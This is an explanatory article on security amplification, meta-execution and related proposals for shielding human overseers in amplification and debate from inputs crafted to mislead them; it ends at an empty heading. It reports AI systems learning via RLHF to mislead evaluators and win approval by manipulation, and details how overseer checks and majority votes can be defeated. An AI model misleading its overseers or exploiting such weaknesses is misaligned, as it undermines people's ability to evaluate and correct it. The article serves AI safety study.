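# Protecting the human overseer in AI amplification and debate from inputs crafted to mislead them

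## How an AI's human overseer can be attacked through what they read

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to do, or even check, alone. Paul Christiano and other OpenAI researchers described each method in a 2018 paper. Both methods depend on a human overseer, who is a person, or a group of people following a set procedure, whose judgments train or evaluate the AI system. Overseers work by reading questions, answers, arguments and extracts from documents. Some of this text may mislead them, and some may come from a person or machine with a stake in doing so. Security amplification, which Christiano proposed in 2016, is an attempt to combine many overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

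### Where the human judgment sits

When a task has no automatic score, the usual way to train a system is to have people demonstrate the task or rate attempts at it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, considered tasks where this fails, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person can say which design looks better, but that snap judgment may be poor, and waiting to see how a design performs takes ten years for each new piece of data.

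Amplification means using many copies of an agent together to do what one copy cannot. In the 2018 version, a human splits a hard question into subquestions, such as what each design will cost, whom it will serve and what could go wrong. Copies of the current AI system answer these, and the human combines the replies into a final answer. In the next step, called distillation, developers train a model that needs less compute to reproduce these joint answers in a single step. That model then serves as the assistant in the next round, so the human gets better help each time. The only standard for a good answer is how the human splits questions and weighs replies, which is why Christiano and colleagues hold that a human has to be involved.

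If developers could repeat this forever with perfect training, they would arrive at HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as a massive tree of humans who consult each other to answer questions. In the idealized form, they are all copies of one human, and each can pass subquestions to further copies. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a small example in which each worker has 15 minutes. To calculate 351 × 5,019, the worker at the top can ask another copy for 300 × 5,019, get the remaining pieces the same way, and add up the results. Nobody can build the full tree, but it matters as a target because a model that imitated it perfectly would behave badly on any input where the tree would.

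*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one system answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not know any of this beforehand. The scheme relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so systems trained to win should end up telling the truth. After training, users can take the opening answers without running the debate, in which case the judge influences those answers only through training.

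In practice a person would make only a fraction of these judgments, because human time is expensive. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the human splits questions and combines answers, and use it to generate training data. Irving and colleagues suggest similarly training a model of the judge to decide most debates. These models can therefore reproduce any flaw in the person's judgment many thousands of times. The 2018 amplification experiments did not test this danger, because they used five algorithmic puzzles and replaced the human with a hand-written program.

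### What counts as an attack, and where attacks come from

In this literature, an attack is an input that reliably makes an overseer stop cooperating or judge badly. It might be an argument that is far more persuasive than its merits justify, a threat, or a string of text that triggers a quirk of the screen the overseer is reading from. An overseer who judges badly may still be trying to help when they approve a false answer. One who has stopped cooperating is worse for the group, because they may write answers meant to manipulate whoever reads them. Christiano uses "corrigible" to describe the disposition that an attack destroys, which is to honestly help the people in charge and leave them able to correct the system.

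The most obvious source of attack is an outside adversary. A criminal, a competitor or a hostile AI system writes something that the group will later read, such as a web page, a submitted document or the question itself. A group that splits questions writes a lot of text itself, so an input could look harmless to its first reader and still lead a copy further down the tree to write out the damaging argument.

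An attack can also come from the model in training, even if no one means harm. When developers reward a system for human approval, training favors whatever raises approval, including misleading the human. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximize reported satisfaction may "effectively manipulate users into providing high ratings". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured a mild form of this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's ratings. Training made the model better at convincing time-pressed evaluators on a question-answering task, but no better at the task itself, and the evaluators' false positive rate (how often they passed a wrong answer as right) rose by 24.1%. Debate openly creates the same incentive, since its systems win by convincing a judge. Irving and colleagues admit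 that this sounds dangerous, but reply that the problem is not unique to debate, since ordinary reward-trained agents can already learn to fool their reward functions.

Overseers can also be misled by accident, without an adversary or any reward for misleading them. A large tree of copies will ask a huge number of questions, many of them unlike anything people normally think about. One copy might run a search program and get back an argument that happens to corrupt its reader, though nobody designed it to do harm. Selection inside the group can do similar damage, because an idea that makes its readers pass it on will reach more readers whether or not it is true. Hubinger hopes that all the optimization in HCH will come from its humans and none from this sort of "memetic selection", and accepts as a valid concern that humans in the tree could carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on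 purpose.

The source of an attack affects how effective the group should expect it to be. In an accident, nobody is looking for the weak spot, so a rare enough attack may never turn up. Approval training is a kind of search that settles on text that raises ratings. An adversary searches deliberately and can reuse an attack that works. Rarity offers little protection against approval training or an adversary, even if only one text in a trillion would work, because the risk depends on how much work it takes to find that text.

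### How the weakness spreads

The overseer's weaknesses pass to the model through the arithmetic of training. In RLHF, developers show people pairs of answers and fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to the choices people make. A common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer y to answer y′ depends on the gap between their scores r:

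P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Suppose that 60% of the time, people choose an answer that agrees with them over an equally good one that doesn't. A perfectly fitted reward model scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Developers then train the AI system to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the system originally gave the two answers equally often, the optimally trained system gives the agreeable answer about 58 times as often as the other (e^(0.405/0.1)), so the raters' 60% preference becomes about 98% in the system.

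More data would not stop raters' bias from shaping the learned reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the reward that training would reach with unlimited comparisons and a reward model able to match people's preferences exactly. Even then, a single measure of the raters' bias determines whether the reward favors sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already believe. Real preference data also show evidence of such biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that annotators systematically reward sycophantic answers and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew toward longer answers.

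A preference for agreement is a bias and hardly an attack, but an attack can affect training in the same way. If a certain passage makes overseers approve a false answer nearly every time, the fitted reward will favor answers that contain the passage. Training by imitation has the same problem more directly, because a model that faithfully copies an overseer will also copy what the overseer does after reading the attack, and better imitation makes this more certain.

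An attack can also spread within a group of overseers. Ought notes that in any recursive scheme a mistake by the human at the top makes the overall answer wrong, and that a wrong answer lower down can do the same if the workers who use it are not careful. A corrupted copy can do more damage than a mistaken one, because its answer can carry the attack up to the copy that asked, and its subquestions can carry it down to copies that would not otherwise have seen it. If developers then distill the group's answers, the corruption goes into the next model, and every assistant in the next round starts out with it. A plain tree of overseers may well be easier to attack than a single overseer, because it has many more readers and an attacker may need to corrupt only one of them.

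### Why a majority vote does not help

Groups have a good defense against bad luck. Take a copy that fails by chance on 1% of questions, perhaps from a lapse of attention. A tree that needs 100 such copies all to get their part right will fail about 63% of the time, since 0.99^100 is roughly 0.37. Reliability amplification is the name for combining agents so as to reduce failures of this kind, and the simplest version gives the same question to several copies and goes with the majority. With 11 copies, the majority fails only when at least six of them fail at once:

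P(majority fails) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(11−k) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is between four and five failures in 10 billion questions, against one in 100 for a copy working alone. (Real questions often have many acceptable answers, so the copies would have to talk and settle on one before a vote meant anything. This makes the scheme harder to run, though the basic idea survives.)

The whole gain depends on the assumption that the copies fail independently. But they are copies of one person with the same blind spot, so if all 11 read an attack that reliably misleads one of them, it misleads them all and the majority fails every time. If one question in a million carries such an attack, the group's failure rate cannot fall below one in a million, however many copies vote, and an adversary who knows the attack has no reason to use it so rarely.

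Replacing the copies with different people helps only in part. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. That should work to the extent that the judges hold different beliefs. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under shared conditions may share the resulting bias, and the usual quality check, seeing whether raters agree, does not remove a shared bias. This check would also fail if the same text misled every judge, since they would all agree.

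Adding more votes is therefore not enough to protect the overseer. Christiano thinks a group could plausibly be harder to attack than its members, even when they all share the same weakness, if no single overseer sees a whole input (a procedure called meta-execution) and the pieces they do see are simple enough to be safe. He thinks the step could plausibly be repeated under the same conditions, by building groups out of groups. If each round doubled the work of finding an attack, 20 rounds would multiply it by about a million. Critics object that people shown only small pieces can't use much of what they know, so the group may be secure but not very capable. Others would rather keep the group away from dangerous inputs than train it to withstand them, by choosing the human carefully and ruling out some kinds of question. Supporters of debate would let the judge read the suspect text, but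 alongside a rival AI system that wins by pointing out the manipulation.

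## The 2016 proposal: no single overseer sees the whole input

In October 2016, Christiano proposed security amplification, which uses many copies of a policy A to build a significantly more secure policy, A⁺. A policy is any settled way of responding to inputs, such as a careful person answering questions or a model trained to imitate that person. A policy's security is the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly. A⁺ can be far slower than A, perhaps taking a day to answer when A takes a second.

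Christiano admits that "behaves badly" is imprecise, and explains it as failing to do even roughly what people want. He prefers to measure how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are. Difficulty can be measured in several ways, since an attack that would take a con artist years to think of might take a computer an afternoon. Christiano asks only that amplification greatly increase the difficulty on some measure. This may be too lenient, because attackers will use whichever method is easiest for them, and making the other methods harder doesn't slow them down.

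### Why each round must multiply the attacker's work

Christiano wants every round to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Doubling the attacker's work each round would turn a one-hour attack into one that takes about 120 years after 20 rounds, while adding an hour each round would bring it to only 21 hours, which would do little to deter an attacker.

The time the defender needs also multiplies with each round, unless something reduces it. If A⁺ takes a day to do what A does in a second, a further round built from A⁺ in the same way would take 86,400 days, or about 237 years, to give one answer. Developers therefore have to distill the group into a fast model after each round and build the next group from copies of that model. This process aims only to remove the weaknesses that the models inherited from the human, and doesn't necessarily make them smarter.

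If this worked, developers could run a massive search for whatever the resulting judge approved of most and safely use what they found, even if the judge was not very capable.

The process must start with a human who is already fairly hard to attack. Overseers in a group constantly read each other's messages, so if ordinary messages often corrupted their readers, the group would fail even without an attacker. Christiano thinks people meet this requirement, since developers can set up a human overseer whom other humans can't reliably exploit.

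The group also can't rely on finding its weaknesses and patching them one at a time. An attacker needs only one weakness the group has missed, and may be smarter than the group. With enough time and copies, a group might well discover that a phrase corrupts its members and learn to avoid it. Christiano doesn't count this as security amplification, because it wouldn't help a weak agent that has to become safer reasonably quickly. He wants a method that makes attacks harder even when nobody in the group knows what the attacks are.

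### How meta-execution works

His candidate is meta-execution. In an ordinary tree of overseers, the person at the top reads the question and decides how to split it up. In meta-execution, that person is instead asked what to do about an input they can't see, and they work on it through pointers, which are labels that stand for a piece of text without showing it. Ought describes this as a level of indirection, because a group of overseers works out each action that one overseer would have taken in the ordinary tree.

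Take a shop's automated assistant that receives the message "Cancel my Friday order". The system might store the message like this:

| Pointer | What is behind it |
|---|---|
| [a] | the sentence with the list of words [b] |
| [b] | the list that starts with the word [c] and continues with the words [d] |
| [c] | the word that starts with the letter [e] and continues with the letters [f] |

The first overseer sees only the question "What should an agent in state [s] do after receiving input [a]?", where [s] stands for whatever the assistant remembers about the customer. An overseer can follow a pointer such as [s] to see what it refers to, create a fresh copy of themselves, message a copy and get its reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked.

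The first overseer creates a copy and asks what [a] means. The copy follows the pointer, learns that [a] is a sentence, and considers the three places where its four words can be split in two. For each split, it asks further copies what the two parts are likely to mean, and then which pairs of meanings fit together. Those copies split their parts the same way until they reach single words. One overseer sees "Friday" and replies that it probably names a day of the week. Another sees "order" and lists a purchase, a command and an arrangement.

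A third overseer, who gets these replies as pointers, might see that one part of the phrase refers to a day, [g], and that the other may refer to a purchase. They suggest two readings, a purchase made on [g] and a purchase due to arrive on [g], without knowing which day [g] is. The first overseer eventually learns that the customer wants to undo a purchase, [h], and asks another copy whether exactly one purchase on the account fits the description. If two fit, the assistant should ask the customer which one they mean. The system can build this reply in pieces too, asking for its first character, then for the rest of the string, and so on. No overseer has read the customer's whole message or needs to read the whole reply.

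This is slow. If every copy starts from scratch, finding the meaning of a sentence with n words takes 3^(n−1) questions about the meanings of phrases. That is 27 questions for the four-word message and about 1.16 billion for a 20-word sentence. Ought suggests saving answers for reuse, which would reduce the totals to 10 and 210, the number of unbroken runs of words in each. Christiano also gives each computation a budget, such as a billion operations. Viewing or sending a message uses one operation, and an overseer who runs out must reply at once.

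Messages never change once written, so an overseer who wants a sorted list gets a pointer to a new list. Christiano chose this design so that an overseer only has to work out which reply would be most helpful, without knowing what other parts of the group are doing with the same text. It should also limit the damage from a corrupted overseer, who can send bad messages but can't secretly rewrite what others have stored.

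Pointers protect the group most directly when an overseer decides what to do without looking behind them, because the hidden text then can't influence the decision. Other overseers do read text that depends on the input, but most of it comes from fellow overseers who are trying not to write anything that would corrupt a reader, so an attacker who chooses the input has to overcome their efforts. Overseers who look directly at small pieces of the input lack this protection, because the attacker chooses exactly what those pieces contain. If a single word could corrupt its reader, splitting sentences into words wouldn't help. The rules also don't force anyone to be careful, since an overseer can keep following pointers until they have read everything.

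Christiano applied the idea to three imagined weaknesses. He says he can't argue convincingly that meta-execution would fix any of them, only that it plausibly might. He was also looking for an "obstruction", his term for a type of weakness that doesn't become much harder to exploit after a round of amplification.

### A phrase that corrupts its reader

Suppose an overseer fails badly whenever they see, or even think of, a certain unusual phrase of a few words. Showing them the text one letter at a time would not protect them, because they might guess the rest of the phrase and fail before reaching the last letter.

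If the phrase is in the input, meta-execution can keep its words apart. A different overseer reads each word, and the others work with descriptions of what the words mean. But the overseers also write many messages of their own, and the attacker may be able to steer one of them into writing the phrase. Christiano proposes that overseers treat the input with suspicion and vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which overseers are likely to write one particular odd phrase despite trying to be unpredictable, which is probably much harder than putting the phrase in the input.

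The attacker also has to succeed often, because the group can run the process several times and take the majority answer. If the phrase ruins 10% of runs, independently, a majority vote over 11 runs fails only about 0.03% of the time. If it ruins 60% of runs, the vote fails about 75% of the time. Random wording is meant to make the copies' failures independent, because voting can't help when every copy reads the same attack.

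The defense works best when there are many ways to say the same thing. It is weaker when the input is about a person with an unusual name, because overseers will keep writing the name however much they vary the rest. Christiano accepts that the method can't protect an overseer who fails on common phrases, and he would say that such an overseer wasn't secure enough to start with. He also doesn't expect one round to break a long message into single words. One round might teach the system to handle messages by splitting them into sentences, and another to handle sentences by splitting them into words.

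### An argument that convinces when it shouldn't

Handling words carefully won't protect anyone from a bad argument that is persuasive in any wording. Christiano worries about arguments from intelligences more powerful than humans, some of which might convince people of almost anything. At some point the group has to decide whether an argument is good.

He proposes that overseers evaluate arguments in outline. For example, a vivid, flattering report might argue that a bridge is safe because it passed its load tests, and bridges that pass their load tests are safe. The prose might win over someone who read the report. In meta-execution, an overseer would instead judge whether conclusion [x] follows from [a] and [b]. They could find out that [a] puts something in a category and that [b] says everything in that category has a certain property, and so confirm the logic without learning that the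 subject was a bridge. Other overseers would check whether [b] is true, perhaps by looking for bridges that passed their tests and later fell down.

Few real arguments are this tidy. Christiano thinks people can find at least slightly abstract ways of evaluating arguments that are more accurate than their direct reactions, but he treats this as an empirical question that researchers can study with human volunteers. If the defense fails, he thinks the most likely reason is that overseers can't judge arguments in outline and have to go back to reading them whole.

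Even if overseers can do this, it may not make them safer. Someone who knows in advance that they will evaluate an argument correctly and end up believing X might as well believe X now. But in Christiano's sense, an argument is unreasonably compelling if it would persuade people, yet a full account of how it did so would leave them thinking they shouldn't have been persuaded. Seeing the evaluation in outline gives overseers a chance to notice this. If the outline seems fine but the conclusion is wrong, either they were misled by the outline or one of the steps contains a smaller bad argument, which another round might catch by breaking that step down.

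An outline that misleads raises the possibility of what Christiano calls a fixed point. An attacker might find an argument that convinces an overseer, that still convinces them when they study an outline of how they evaluated it, that convinces them again when they study an outline of that second evaluation, and so on forever. He accepts that such an argument would be an obstruction. If finding one takes F hours, and each round multiplies the original difficulty d by c, then after n rounds the attacker's work is at most

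min(d × cⁿ, F)

With d at one hour, c at 2 and F at 10,000 hours, no round after the 14th makes the system any safer.

Christiano isn't sure a fixed point should be called an attack. He finds it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he thinks an argument that survives scrutiny at every level is probably convincing for reasons the overseer endorses. It is hard to say what would make such an argument unreasonable.

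This is a decent reply when the trick depends on style, flattery or confusion, since an outline removes most of that. It is much weaker when overseers share a false belief about what counts as good evidence. Suppose they all think that confident witnesses are almost always right, and an attacker supplies a confident witness who is lying. The overseers believe the witness, and when they review their decision, trusting someone confident seems sensible to them. They can repeat this review at any level of abstraction and approve the false conclusion every time. This kind of fixed point isn't very unusual.

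Christiano could say that overseers who make this honest mistake are still cooperating and can accept correction. That seems fair for false beliefs about witnesses or bridges, but less so for an argument that persuades overseers, even after full reflection, to stop helping the people in charge. The overseers would endorse their reasons, but the people in charge would still have lost control of the system. From their point of view, the argument is an attack even if the overseers reasoned well by their own standards. Christiano concludes only that there isn't obviously a problem, and that the situation needs to be better understood.

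### An intuition that gives the wrong answer

Some judgments don't break down into steps. A person may answer a question in only 20 seconds and have no idea how they did it. Most such answers may be right, but an attacker can make a decision depend on the wrong ones. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally.

The group can't inspect the intuition directly, so the proposed defenses are indirect. Overseers can ask about many random variations of the question, in case one particular description causes the problem, and look at the patterns in the answers. They can also examine the question in outline for signs that intuition is unreliable in this sort of case.

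Asking about variations removes only some of the error. For a question with a numerical answer, suppose that each reply is the sum of the truth t, a fixed bias b in the person's intuition, and an effect wᵢ of how that version was worded:

replyᵢ = t + b + wᵢ

If the wording effects cancel out, the average over many versions approaches t + b. A person who always underestimates how quickly a doubling quantity grows will do so in every version, so the average will also be too low.

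The group can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. Suppose overseers think there is a 1% chance that some action is extremely important, and that a person is ten times as likely to feel alarmed if it is than if it is not. Learning of the person's alarm should raise their estimate to about 9%. The alarmed person may feel certain, so it helps that somebody else makes the decision. This works only if the group knows roughly how far to trust the reaction, which is difficult when the attacker has picked a question on which intuition is unusually bad. If an intuition passes all these checks, Christiano again doubts that there are grounds for calling it a vulnerability. This reply has the same gap as before, because a bias can pass every check that people who share it would think of making.

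### When no overseer has done anything wrong

A group can still go wrong even if none of its members reads anything that corrupts them. Christiano later awarded Eric Langlois a prize for a criticism of his approach along these lines. Meta-execution is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Ought makes the same observation about any system that combines pointers with subquestions, in which each worker could carry out a single step of a simple computer. Langlois feared that an attacker could write an input that the group would in effect run as a program, with each overseer making one harmless-looking move and the moves together producing whatever the attacker wanted.

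Langlois acknowledged that a particular group of overseers may not be vulnerable to this, even though the framework allows it. But the record of ordinary software isn't encouraging. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an ongoing catalogue of systems that unexpectedly proved able to run arbitrary programs, warns that almost any sufficiently complex system may have this ability by accident unless its designers carefully prevent it. Attackers already take over programs by stringing together fragments of the programs' own code. William Saunders added that inputs that do this to a group of overseers might be hard to find, but that overseers who see only small pieces may also be worse at noticing them. Meta-execution could therefore make the group as a whole less safe even while it protects each overseer.

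Things can go wrong this way without an attacker. In a later essay, *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group that asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behavior would be best according to those values. Both questions seem innocent, but the group is now pursuing its own estimate of the user's values, and the user may no longer be able to correct it. He doesn't think common sense is enough to prevent this, because overseers would need to understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous.

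As a possible remedy, Ought suggests letting an overseer request a pointer to the record of the whole computation and have copies of the overseer investigate it. They might ask, for example, whether any part of the group had searched through more than a million options. But Ought notes that the investigators see only small pieces of the record, so they may already need to be good at understanding large computations before they can fix whatever stops the group from understanding them.

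### What the method leaves unprotected

Christiano says that security amplification addresses only weaknesses that come from the human. Machine learning adds others, since a trained model can fail on strange inputs that the group it learned from would have handled, and some models may be unable to represent a secure policy at all. Because each round ends with distillation, the final model will have whatever flaws that step introduces, even if amplification has removed every human weakness. Christiano thinks the result would be, at best, as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it.

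The method also can't protect an overseer from the agent they are training. During distillation, the overseer has to understand what the new model is doing well enough to reward the right behavior, a problem Christiano calls informed oversight. If the model can fool the overseer at this stage, the distilled version may be no more secure than the one before it. More amplification won't solve this, because repeated amplification is practical only if distillation already works.

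Christiano was most uncertain whether meta-execution can work at all while keeping the group trying to do what people want. Even if it can, he expected it to be hard to tell whether it improves security. Researchers can at least try it with people as the overseers. He suggested testing whether a group can judge arguments in outline at least as well as people judge them directly, and whether it can make decisions without any member encountering a chosen idea, even when the inputs are designed to bring that idea up. Experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project for part of a summer made him more optimistic, though he later added that it can't work on its own.

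## The 2018 argument that simple enough questions are safe

The 2016 proposal had no measure of how hard an attack is to find, so it was hard to say how much a round of amplification would achieve. Christiano tried to provide one in *universality and security amplification* (2018). He ranks questions by complexity and suggests that any attack on a careful person must be fairly complex. If a group can break every question into pieces simpler than any such attack, its members should never encounter one.

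He considers systems that communicate by text, and counts as an attack any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person at the other end. This definition excludes honest errors of judgment, so a set of questions could be safe in this sense and still produce many mistakes.

### How the argument works

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k⁰ be the level at which questions become too simple to break down further. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k⁰.

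Suppose the simplest attack has a complexity of 40, and a group can break any question above 25 into pieces at least 5 points simpler. An input of 40 could defeat a single overseer, but the group's members would see only pieces of 35 or less, which are all safe. An attacker would need an input of at least 45 to show any member a piece of 40. A group made of such groups would raise this minimum to 50, and 20 rounds of this grouping would raise it to 140. Christiano hopes there would eventually be no attacks at any feasible level of complexity.

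Complexity is a logarithm, so each extra point doubles the number of random questions someone would expect to try before finding the attack. Adding 5 points a round multiplies that number by 32 each time, so it isn't the slow progress that the 2016 proposal ruled out.

Christiano lists five things that the argument needs:

1. a procedure for breaking questions down, for which he proposes meta-execution
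2. a suitable definition of complexity
3. a reason to believe that every question above k⁰ breaks into strictly simpler pieces
4. a reason to believe that every question below k⁰ is safe
5. a reason to believe that a group behaves corrigibly if all its members do

If the group breaks every question into tiny ones, it is easier to believe that none of them is an attack, but breaking questions down that far is hard. Stopping at larger questions is easier but leaves more room for an attack. There may be no stopping point that is both practical and safe. Even if there is one, critics doubt that the overseers would keep enough of their knowledge, and Christiano himself doubts that cooperative members always make a cooperative group.

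### What makes a question complex

Christiano starts by imagining that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He considers all the strategies he could use that aren't actively evil, and picks one of those at random. He might type a random string 5% of the time, ask about something in his own life 2% of the time, and 15% of the time sort the possible questions into a hierarchy and flip a coin at each branch. He leaves 80% for everything else. (The figures add up to 102%, so they are clearly only illustrative.)

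The probability that this process produces a question Q is µ(Q), and the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20.

Complexity is different from length. A ten-word question that people often ask may be quite simple, while a string of ten random letters has a complexity of more than 50 bits, because there are about 141 trillion such strings and the process rarely produces random strings.

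Excluding evil strategies matters because if the process sometimes tried to think of the most manipulative question possible, attacks would come up often and would count as simple. With those strategies excluded, complexity measures how unlikely someone is to ask a question in good faith, rather than how much work a hostile person would need to find it.

About half of the time, the process generates a random question, works out how the group would answer it, and outputs one of the subquestions that come up along the way. Subquestions that come up often in reasoning therefore count as simple even if nobody would ask them without that context. For example, a group that handles customers' orders would constantly ask "Which day does [g] refer to?", even though it would be an odd way to start a conversation.

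### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

Suppose that every question breaks into N subquestions. The process can produce a given subquestion Q′ by using the subquestion strategy (probability 1/2), generating one of the parent questions Qᵢ that lead to Q′, and then choosing Q′ from that parent's N subquestions (probability 1/N). Adding up all the possible parents gives

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

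A subquestion Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when the possible parents of Q′ are together more than 2N times as probable as Q. In other words, someone who saw only Q′ should have less than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing which question it came from.

If N is 16, then 2N is 32, or 2⁵. Each subquestion must therefore discard about 5 bits of information about its parent just to be sure of being no more complex than the parent. If 64 equally probable questions could lead to it, it discards 6 bits and is at least 1 bit simpler. If only eight could, it discards 3 bits and may be up to 2 bits more complex than the question it came from. For a subquestion that discards b bits, the general rule is

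k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) − b + log₂(2N)

To guarantee the 5-point drop in the earlier example, each subquestion would have to discard 10 bits.

Pointers are a good way to discard information. In Christiano's example, an overseer who wants to know whether an event was a cause of the Great Depression asks "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer to the event. The same subquestion could come up in deciding whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or in thousands of other inquiries. If the subquestion named an obscure event instead, it could have come from far fewer inquiries.

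Randomness also helps. When overseers vary their wording, an attacker can influence only the probability of each question, which Christiano writes as a distribution η. He defines the complexity of η as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), roughly the logarithm of how many draws from µ it takes to get one draw from η. Suppose an overseer chooses evenly among 1,024 wordings, each with a complexity of 40 bits. The random choice has a complexity of 30 bits, because a draw from µ can match any of the 1,024 wordings. Christiano also suggests a version that ignores a small share of the overseer's choices, so that one unusual wording doesn't determine the overall complexity.

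None of this proves that a group can always make questions simpler. An attacker could write a treatise in an invented vocabulary, with each term defined only by the others. Most subquestions about it would mention these terms, which would reveal that they came from the treatise. Pointers could hide some of the terms, but overseers would have to read what they pointed to whenever the meaning mattered. The group could keep splitting the treatise for a long time without making its questions much simpler.

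Christiano thinks it is important that the links from subquestions to questions form a small-set expander, a network in which every small cluster has many connections to the rest. This would rule out closed worlds like the treatise, since any small family of subquestions would have many possible parents outside it. He doesn't show that meta-execution has this property.

He says of his definition of complexity, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". One problem is that it depends on whose strategies the process uses, so a question that is simple for a programmer may be complex for a nurse. He also doesn't say exactly which strategies count as evil. Nobody can calculate µ for a real question, so the inequality is more useful for seeing what a good breakdown would have to do than for checking whether a particular one does it.

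### How many questions people could test

The argument also works only if the simplest questions are safe, and Christiano thinks people could test this directly. He asks how many random questions a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher, aware of all the dangers anyone has thought of, could face before one turned out to be an attack.

A person who generated one question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to reach 100 million. Christiano nevertheless says that testing 100 million seems easy, partly because people can generate questions in batches, for example by writing one template and filling in the details in thousands of ways. The testers would then try only the questions that looked like possible attacks.

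They could also search for attacks deliberately. Christiano suspects that a little selection pressure would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If he is right, ten people working for a year would find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random questions would, and the 50 years would fall to between five years and 18 days. Red teams, whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses, could do this while others collected training data.

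Even so, finding no attacks would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an attack comes up on average once in 100 million random questions, a sample of 100 million has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a sample of 300 million. Testers who deliberately search for attacks can find only the kinds they can imagine, and they would probably skip one that looked like an ordinary question. A tester who met a real attack would, by definition, stop cooperating and might not report it, so somebody else would have to watch for changes in the testers' behavior.

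Christiano feels "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contains no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰. He isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. Picking out one question from sets of these sizes takes about 27 and 100 bits, respectively. A person who hears 100 questions a day for 80 years hears about 3 million, so hearing 10⁸ would take more than 30 lifetimes.

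He would be surprised if a search of 100 million questions found an attack on a careful overseer, and he suspects that developers could strengthen the overseer if it did. This seems reasonable for 100 million questions (27 bits), but he offers no data, and testing can't reach much further. Ten people who together covered the equivalent of 2 billion random questions a year would need 500 years to reach 10¹² (40 bits). For most of the range up to 100 bits, people would have to rely on arguments about what makes a question safe.

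### Overseers who read freely and overseers who don't

Christiano's argument requires a very different overseer from the one many of his other essays suggest. Saunders (2018) distinguished the two in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to handle an input, and can read as much of it as time allows, along with the results of any work they delegate. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs and replies that belong to a fixed, finite set, but can pass other information along by pointer without looking at it.

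Saunders converted Christiano's two estimates into amounts of text and image to illustrate how little a low-bandwidth overseer would see. The last column below gives the bits per item that each conversion implies.

| Type of input | Set of 10⁸ inputs | Set of 10³⁰ inputs | Bits per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of gray | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 | 2.6 |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 | 13.3 |
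| Any lowercase letters | 5 | 20 | 4.7 |

The figures for typical English look too generous. At 2.6 bits a word, a reader could always narrow the next word down to about six equally likely options, but ordinary writing is less predictable than that. At 6 bits a word, the limits would be about 4 and 17 words.

The conversions also treat all inputs of a given type as equally likely, while Christiano's measure depends on how common a question is. He describes the restricted overseer as someone who can respond only to the billion most common queries. That list might include some fairly long questions and leave out many short ones.

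Overseers could still do some useful work with such small inputs. The discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Wei Dai, 2018), a reply to Christiano's essay, gives the example of asking an overseer for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean. The overseer might answer with a pointer to the fact that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. It would then have contributed some knowledge without learning why anyone wanted it.

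Saunders thinks Christiano believes that high-bandwidth overseers would probably become misaligned after enough rounds of amplification. Each round uses more copies, and any of them could encounter an attack and spread it. Saunders also warns against crediting one version with the advantages of both. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to understand, and people could build some form of it today. But Christiano thinks the low-bandwidth version is more likely to work, so his optimism is not a reason to trust high-bandwidth oversight.

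A commenter on Saunders's post suggested using high-bandwidth overseers to design the low-bandwidth one, so that the riskier high-bandwidth group would handle fewer inputs and run for less time. A group of 10¹⁵ copies might be enough for this job and still avoid a failure that would be likely in a group of 10²⁰. If one copy in 10¹⁷ went wrong, the smaller group would have about a 1% chance of containing a bad copy, while the larger one would contain about 1,000 of them. But another commenter pointed out that a corrupted group might hide an attack in the design that would corrupt the people who checked it.

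### Why a lookup table could replace the overseer

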